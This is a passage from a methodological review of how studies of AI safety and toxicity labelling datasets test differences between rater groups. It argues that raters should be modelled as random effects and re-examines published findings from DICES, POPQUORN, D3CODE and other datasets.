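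An *informative prior* uses outside knowledge, such as the rater variance in similar datasets. It prevents the variance from being estimated as zero, but if the new raters vary more than the old ones, the resulting interval will be too narrow. Saakyan and colleagues use a flat prior for the probability that a rater from a given cultural group calls an item unsafe. If all three raters from a group call it unsafe, their method gives a 94% probability that most of the group would agree. With a prior that has a mean of 20% and the weight of five earlier judgements, the same three labels give 50%, so three raters are too few to settle the question without relying heavily on the prior.

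Another option is to treat the cells as random effects, which pulls the estimate for each cell towards the overall average. Suppose the true averages of demographic cells have a variance of 0.02 and each person supplies 100 labels. If a cell's observed average is 0.5 points above the overall average, the estimated difference would be about 0.18 points for a cell of three people and about 0.42 for a cell of 30. This reduces false alarms across many small cells, but it understates the difference for a small group that really is unusual.

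Recruiting more people works better than any of these methods. If that isn't possible, it is more honest to combine cells, or to report a small group's labels without making claims about its population, than to present a low p-value as strong evidence.

### What a dataset must record

All of these methods require knowing which labels came from the same person. A session identifier is a poor substitute for a rater identifier. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, advises against clustering at a finer level than the one at which the treatment varies. Age and country vary between people, so clustering by session is too fine when estimating their effects.

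Suppose each rater in the running example gives their 100 labels in five sessions of 20, and the dataset identifies sessions but not raters. The analyst sees 50 apparent raters per group and gets a standard error of about 0.074, half the correct value, which gives a false-positive rate of about 32%. The problem gets worse in longer datasets if the same people keep coming back.

Pandita and colleagues describe a common practice of collecting three to five labels per item and combining them into one before release. Users of the released data then cannot recover the rater variance.

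*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of how language-technology papers report human annotation, checks whether each paper gives the number of people, the number of items, the number of people per item and the number of items per person. A reader who assumes an intraclass correlation can use these figures to calculate a rough design effect. The figures don't show which people rated which items, so they can be identical for a dataset that mixes age groups in every batch and one that puts them in separate batches.

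A dataset that supports comparisons between rater groups needs to include, for each label:

- A code for the rater that stays the same across sessions and batches, and links to the rater's age, country and other traits.
- A code for the item that stays the same for every rater who judged it.
- The batch, and the vendor or site if there was more than one.

The documentation should also explain how items were assigned to raters. Data tables can look similar whether raters received random items, chose their own or were matched to items by country, but these designs need different analyses. The documentation should also list the items that each rater saw but skipped.

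Rater codes create a privacy risk even if they don't reveal names. Saakyan and colleagues warn that collecting more data about raters makes them easier to identify, and someone who is the only rater with a particular combination of demographic traits is especially exposed. Researchers can publish random codes with broad age bands and share finer details only under an agreement. Removing the codes would protect raters slightly more, but analysts could no longer tell which labels came from the same rater.

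## Do reported rater-group effects survive once raters are modelled?

Many reported differences between groups of raters come from analyses with no term for individual raters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) compares its work with three earlier regression studies of offensive or toxic language, none of which includes such a term. Researchers have since fitted mixed-effects models to some of the same datasets and to similar ones. In these models, several differences between countries and ethnic groups hold up, some differences by age and gender don't, and most of the variation between raters remains unexplained.

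### POPQUORN with and without a rater term

In one of the three studies, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens reported that ratings differed by the rater's gender and age. According to Maurer and colleagues, the original regression had a random intercept for each comment but none for each rater.

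An item intercept alone isn't enough for a valid comparison of rater groups, because the analysis still treats each rater's labels as independent. POPQUORN has about 50 labels per rater. If the intraclass correlation within raters were 0.1 after removing differences between comments, the test would have a false-positive rate of about 42%.

Maurer and colleagues analysed 13,036 of these labels, from 262 raters, with random intercepts for both raters and comments. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) excluded zero. No rater characteristic survived on its own, but two survived in combination with the wording of a comment. Hateful words raised the ratings of older raters more than those of younger ones, and men and women reacted differently to comments that named people.

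Maurer and colleagues suggest that the lost effects may result directly from adding the rater intercept, and devote an appendix to the question. But their main model also differs from the original in other ways. Across their datasets they test up to 5,264 fixed effects at once, with a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls small or uncertain coefficients strongly towards zero. That prior could make a real but modest age difference disappear. To isolate the effect of modelling raters, an analyst would have to add `(1 | rater)` to the original regression and change nothing else.

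With the same method, no main effect of a rater characteristic survived in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where 1,385 raters supplied about 13 labels each. Some interactions did survive, but one of them seems to reflect which raters happened to judge which comments. Hindu raters seemed to find comments with many misspellings and slang words less hateful. Maurer and colleagues inspected the data and found that such comments happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

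### Ethnicity and gender in chatbot safety labels

The two DICES datasets have many more labels per person. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined them into 101,286 labels from 252 raters on 1,340 conversations. In the first two phases of data collection, raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations. In the third, 104 raters in the United States judged 350 others. A later workshop paper, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, reports much the same analysis. The simplest model with demographic traits was:

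```r
label ~ ethnicity + gender + age + education + phase + (1 | rater) + (1 | conversation)
```

The labels are "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", in that order. The researchers fitted a Bayesian *probit* model, which works like the ordinal model described earlier but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The coefficients are on an underlying scale where the residual has a standard deviation of 1. The preprint exponentiates them and incorrectly calls the results odds ratios, which a probit model doesn't produce, so the table below gives them on the original scale. Positive coefficients mean more "unsafe" labels.

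| Comparison | Number of raters | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian minus white | 46 and 48 | 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| Indigenous minus white | 10 and 48 | 0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 |
| Latine minus white | 36 and 48 | 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| Black minus white | 30 and 48 | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| East Asian minus white | 24 and 48 | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Women minus men | 134 and 117 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |

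Three of the five ethnic differences have intervals that exclude zero, even with a random effect for every rater. Raters with the same traits still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.90 on this scale. The largest difference involves South Asian raters, most of whom lived in India, so the data can't separate ethnicity from country or from any difference in how the two pools of contractors worked.

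Homan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other traits. They base this on a second model, which adds interactions between ethnicity and the other traits. Most of its coefficients for ethnicity alone are close to zero, but they compare men of each ethnicity with white men in the first phase, so they don't describe the ethnic groups as a whole.

The interactions themselves are less certain than the papers suggest. In the 2024 version, the coefficient for East Asian women is −0.78, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.13. It means that the gap between women and men is 0.78 lower among East Asian raters than among white raters. The coefficient for South Asian women is 0.50, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.08, which includes zero. Adding up the coefficients gives these approximate chances of an "unsafe" label from a typical university-educated rater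 on an average conversation from the first phase:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

The preprint reports that East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. That figure comes from exponentiating the interaction coefficient alone, which doesn't compare East Asian women with white men.

Testing many combinations also produces some apparent effects by chance. The 2024 model has 21 coefficients that combine ethnicity with being a woman or with age. Two of their intervals exclude zero, and we would expect about one to do so even if none of the combinations mattered. The result for East Asian women is the more credible of the two because it also appears in the researchers' models of the conversations that experts had rated for harm, although those models use many of the same raters.

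Small groups are also a problem. Both papers report that Indigenous raters without a university education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable white raters to call content unsafe, but the data include only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Homan and colleagues give a 94% probability that the effect is positive, which corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

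Another claim depends on even fewer people. The preprint reports that South Asian raters reacted far more strongly than white raters to the conversations in the third phase. That phase recruited only in the United States, where the workshop paper counts five South Asian raters, so the comparison is between at most five Americans and a much larger group who were mostly in India.

### What a random slope changed

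The same researchers asked whether some groups react more strongly to severe content. Experts had rated the severity of about half of the conversations, from benign to extreme. In a model with only random intercepts, the extra effect of severity for Indigenous raters was 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When Homan and colleagues added a random slope for severity over raters, the estimate stayed at 0.23 but the interval widened to between 0.03 and 0.43, so the effect only just survived. The model still has no term that lets the difference between ethnic groups vary from conversation to conversation.

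Differences between rater groups may vary a lot from one conversation to another. Both papers open with an exchange in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encourages them. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Each person contributes only one label to a single conversation, so an ordinary test is appropriate here, and it gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Across all the conversations, the difference between Black and white raters was only 0.13, with an interval that included zero.

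### An age effect that is too precise

Homan and colleagues describe age as a strong predictor on its own, with younger raters more likely to answer "unsafe", although one passage in each paper gives the opposite direction. In the model without interactions, the oldest group scores about 0.58 below the youngest, with an interval from about 0.43 to 0.71, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.07.

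The standard error for the difference between the youngest and oldest groups should be at least twice as large as reported. It can't be below about 0.14 if each person belongs to one age group, given 64 raters in the youngest group, 117 in the oldest and a standard deviation of 0.90 between raters. The same calculation for women and men gives a minimum of about 0.11, which is consistent with the 0.12 implied by the reported interval.

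The likely explanation is that a few people appear in two age groups. The age counts add up to 254, although there were only 252 raters, and some people took part in more than one phase. If someone changed age group between phases, the model can compare that person's earlier and later labels. Their general harshness cancels out, so several hundred labels from one person produce a very precise comparison. But that comparison measures how one person's labels changed between phases, and is almost no evidence of how younger and older people differ in general.

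A random intercept for raters can't prevent this, because it accounts for differences between people but not for changes within a person. Assigning each person a single age group would solve the problem, and anyone could use the public data to check whether the age effect remains.

### Eight datasets with terms for raters and items

Saakyan and colleagues tested rater groups across a wider range of data. They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their geographical background, and found eight: DICES-990, D3CODE, PRISM, CulturalFrames, NLPositionality, DIVE (the safety of generated images), CREHate (hate speech judged by people of five nationalities) and Severity (how upsetting people in eight countries find 66 harmful topics).

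The researchers added demographic traits (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) to the base model described earlier. Separately, they added each rater's *cultural zone*, a group of countries with similar histories and similar answers to the World Values Survey. They used likelihood-ratio tests to check whether each addition improved the fit, and corrected the results for multiple tests.

They also measured how far each addition reduced the rater variance. If the variance between raters is 0.100 in the base model and 0.095 after adding age and gender, those traits account for 5% of it:

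| Dataset | Raters | Rater variance explained by demographics | Rater variance explained by cultural zone | p-value for zone after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 0.005 |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% | below 0.001 |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) | 0.27 |
| DIVE | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | 0.58 |
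| CREHate | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) | 0.008 |
| PRISM | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.012 |
| Severity | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% | below 0.001 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% | below 0.001 |

Demographics and cultural zone each improved the fit in six datasets, though not the same six. Cultural zone still improved the fit in six after accounting for demographics. These are rater-level results, so they are much better evidence than the label-level test in *ModelCitizens*. Demographics reduced rater variance by 5.25% on average and cultural zone by 5.08%, including the datasets where the improvement wasn't significant.

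The average for cultural zone depends heavily on CulturalFrames and falls to 3.2% without it. Because that dataset has a nested design, some of the 18.4% may reflect differences between the images.

Some of the results also depend on how the researchers define culture. In DIVE, cultural zones based on country of birth improve the fit (p = 0.003), but zones based on nationality don't (p = 0.34). In PRISM, zones based on country of birth or residence are significant, but four broad value groups are not (p = 0.73). Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth partly because raters may misreport their nationality to get better-paid work. They also cite the better fit, which makes the p-values for these two datasets somewhat too low. The results for D3CODE, Severity and DICES-990 hold under both definitions.

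The models have no random slopes for cultural zone over items, so the small p-value for Severity is good evidence of a cultural-zone effect on its 66 topics but weaker evidence of one for harmful content in general.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity differ between cultural zones. They found evidence of this only in D3CODE, the largest dataset and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone. The other datasets may have been too small or too unbalanced to show such differences. This is another reason to be cautious about the interactions in DICES, where many combinations of traits have only a few raters.

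### Why a real effect can explain so little

A p-value below 0.001 and a 0.8% reduction in rater variance, as for demographics in D3CODE, can both be correct. When each rater supplies many labels and the effect is small, the likelihood-ratio statistic is roughly:

likelihood-ratio statistic ≈ number of raters × share of rater variance explained

For D3CODE, multiplying the 4,309 raters by the 0.8% of rater variance that age and gender explain gives about 34, which matches the reported improvement in fit. With four coefficients for age and gender, an improvement above 9.5 is significant. To reach that threshold, the traits need to explain only 0.2% of the rater variance in a dataset with 4,309 raters, but about 9% in one with 104. The share of variance therefore measures how much the traits help to predict an individual's harshness, while the p-value only tests whether a difference exists.

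The share is small because people within a group vary so much. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages that differ by *d* standard deviations of harshness within a group. Group membership then explains:

share of rater variance explained = d² / (d² + 4)

A share of 5% corresponds to a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If we drew one rater at random from each group, the one from the harsher group would be harsher only about 63% of the time. Even a difference of one standard deviation would correspond to a share of only 20%.

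In the running example, where the rater variance is 0.1, a share of 5% means a gap of about 0.15 points. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 81 raters per group, each giving 100 labels. A comparison of the 49 youngest and 27 oldest raters in DICES-350 could easily miss a gap that small.

The other 95% includes differences in values, experience and interpretation of the instructions, as well as habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale. Some of it may also be left unexplained because the rater categories are broad. Two people in the same cultural zone can live in different countries and have different religions, so describing raters in more detail might explain more of it.

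A small share can still matter in practice. If one country's average is 0.46 standard deviations higher, recruiting more people from each country won't remove the difference. A safety policy based only on the more lenient country would regularly allow content that people in the stricter one find unsafe. But a person's country alone would not help a developer much in predicting what that person will find unsafe.

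### From groups to individual items

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a narrow pool of raters would misclassify. They divided countries into four quadrants by their values and looked for items that probably only one quadrant would call unsafe. The rate was about 10% in most datasets, and about 3% when they required stronger evidence for each item.

This part of the analysis has no rater effects and uses only the number of "unsafe" labels from each quadrant for each item. That is reasonable for one item, because each person labels it once, but the same people judge many items. In DICES-990, the quadrant that contains India accounts for 107 of the 130 flagged conversations. If the Indian panel happened to include several unusually strict people, they could have put many conversations over the threshold. The 10% figure therefore needs an interval based on resampling raters,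 with each rater's labels kept together.

The method can also flag an item by chance when few people from each quadrant judge it. It accepts a quadrant with as few as three raters. If all four quadrants had three raters, and everyone had a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe regardless of culture, the method would flag about 5% of items. Most of the datasets have more raters than this, so the 5% figure illustrates only the minimum case.

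### Do the effects recur with other raters?

Splitting a large dataset by rater shows how much a result depends on who took part. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the D3CODE raters into two halves that judged the same comments, and fitted a model with random intercepts for raters and comments to each half.

About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The only rater characteristic that survived on its own in both was a score for *care*, which measures how much importance a person places on protecting vulnerable people from harm. Some interactions also recurred, including ones that combined living in Egypt with age or with self-reported social status, but others did not. For example, Egyptian raters differed in their response to abusive words only in the first half.

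The result shows that some of the published effects would probably change with a new panel, even one of about 2,150 people. This doesn't mean that half of the effects are false, because if every effect were real but each half-sample had only a 50% chance of detecting it, about half of those found in one half-sample would reappear in the other.

These results can be reconciled with the strong effect of cultural zone that Saakyan and colleagues found in the same dataset. Saakyan and colleagues test all the zones together, using all the raters. Maurer and colleagues test each country separately against the United States, with half the raters, a prior that shrinks uncertain effects, and several measures of moral values in the same model. If people in one country score higher on care, that score may account for part of the difference between countries. A country can therefore show no clear effect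 in the second analysis even though its raters differ on average from American ones.

Roughly 40% of the surviving effects in D3CODE combine a rater characteristic with particular kinds of words. For example, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. These effects need random slopes, which Maurer and colleagues acknowledge would be informative but found infeasible with their computing resources, so their intervals for these interactions are probably too narrow. The recurrence of the effects in the second half of the raters is some evidence that they would hold with other raters, but not that they would hold with other comments, because both halves judged the same ones.

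The researchers tested new comments and new raters together in the Stanford toxicity data by fitting a model to each of three separately drawn sets of 300 batches. Only two rater characteristics survived in all three, and both were opinions about the specific comment: whether the rater was fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed.

Kumar and colleagues had reported a difference between LGBTQ+ raters and others, but it was not among the effects that survived on their own in all three sets. This is weak evidence against the difference, because raters who find a comment toxic usually also want it removed. A model that includes their opinion on removal therefore leaves little for any group difference to explain. A fair test of the original claim would include a random effect for raters but leave out their other opinions about individual comments.

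### Running both tests on the same labels

The clearest way to learn how much repeated raters matter would be to make the same comparison twice, once by label and once by rater. DICES-350 is well suited to this because it is fully crossed, so both tests give the same estimated gap and any change in the p-value comes from the treatment of uncertainty. For the youngest and oldest raters, the analysis could go as follows:

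1. Code each label as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 otherwise, which keeps the grid complete.
2. Compare all the labels from the 49 youngest raters with all those from the 27 oldest, using an ordinary test for two proportions.
3. Calculate each rater's share of "unsafe" labels and compare the 76 shares with Welch's t-test.
4. Fit a logistic mixed-effects model with a random intercept for raters, and a random intercept and group slope for conversations.
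5. Shuffle the 76 raters at random into groups of 49 and 27, repeat the label-level test from step 2, and do this 1,000 times.

The last step, which shuffles whole raters as GRASP does, measures the false-positive rate directly. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of the shuffles.

The DICES models suggest the size of the discrepancy. The preprint appears to list exponentiated standard deviations, and converting the value for raters in the model without demographics gives a standard deviation of about 0.85. If a quarter of the labels are "unsafe", this implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.16. Any gap above about 1 percentage point would then be significant in the label-level test, while the t-test on raters would require about 8 points. The label-level test would give a false positive in close to 80% of the shuffles.

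The same exercise would work for gender and for the larger ethnic groups. It would also show how much of the rater variance each trait explains, which the published DICES models can't do. The standard deviation between raters rises from 0.85 in the model without demographics to 0.90 in the model with them, probably because the second model leaves out the 44 raters who didn't report their ethnicity. Fitting both models to the same raters would make the two figures comparable.
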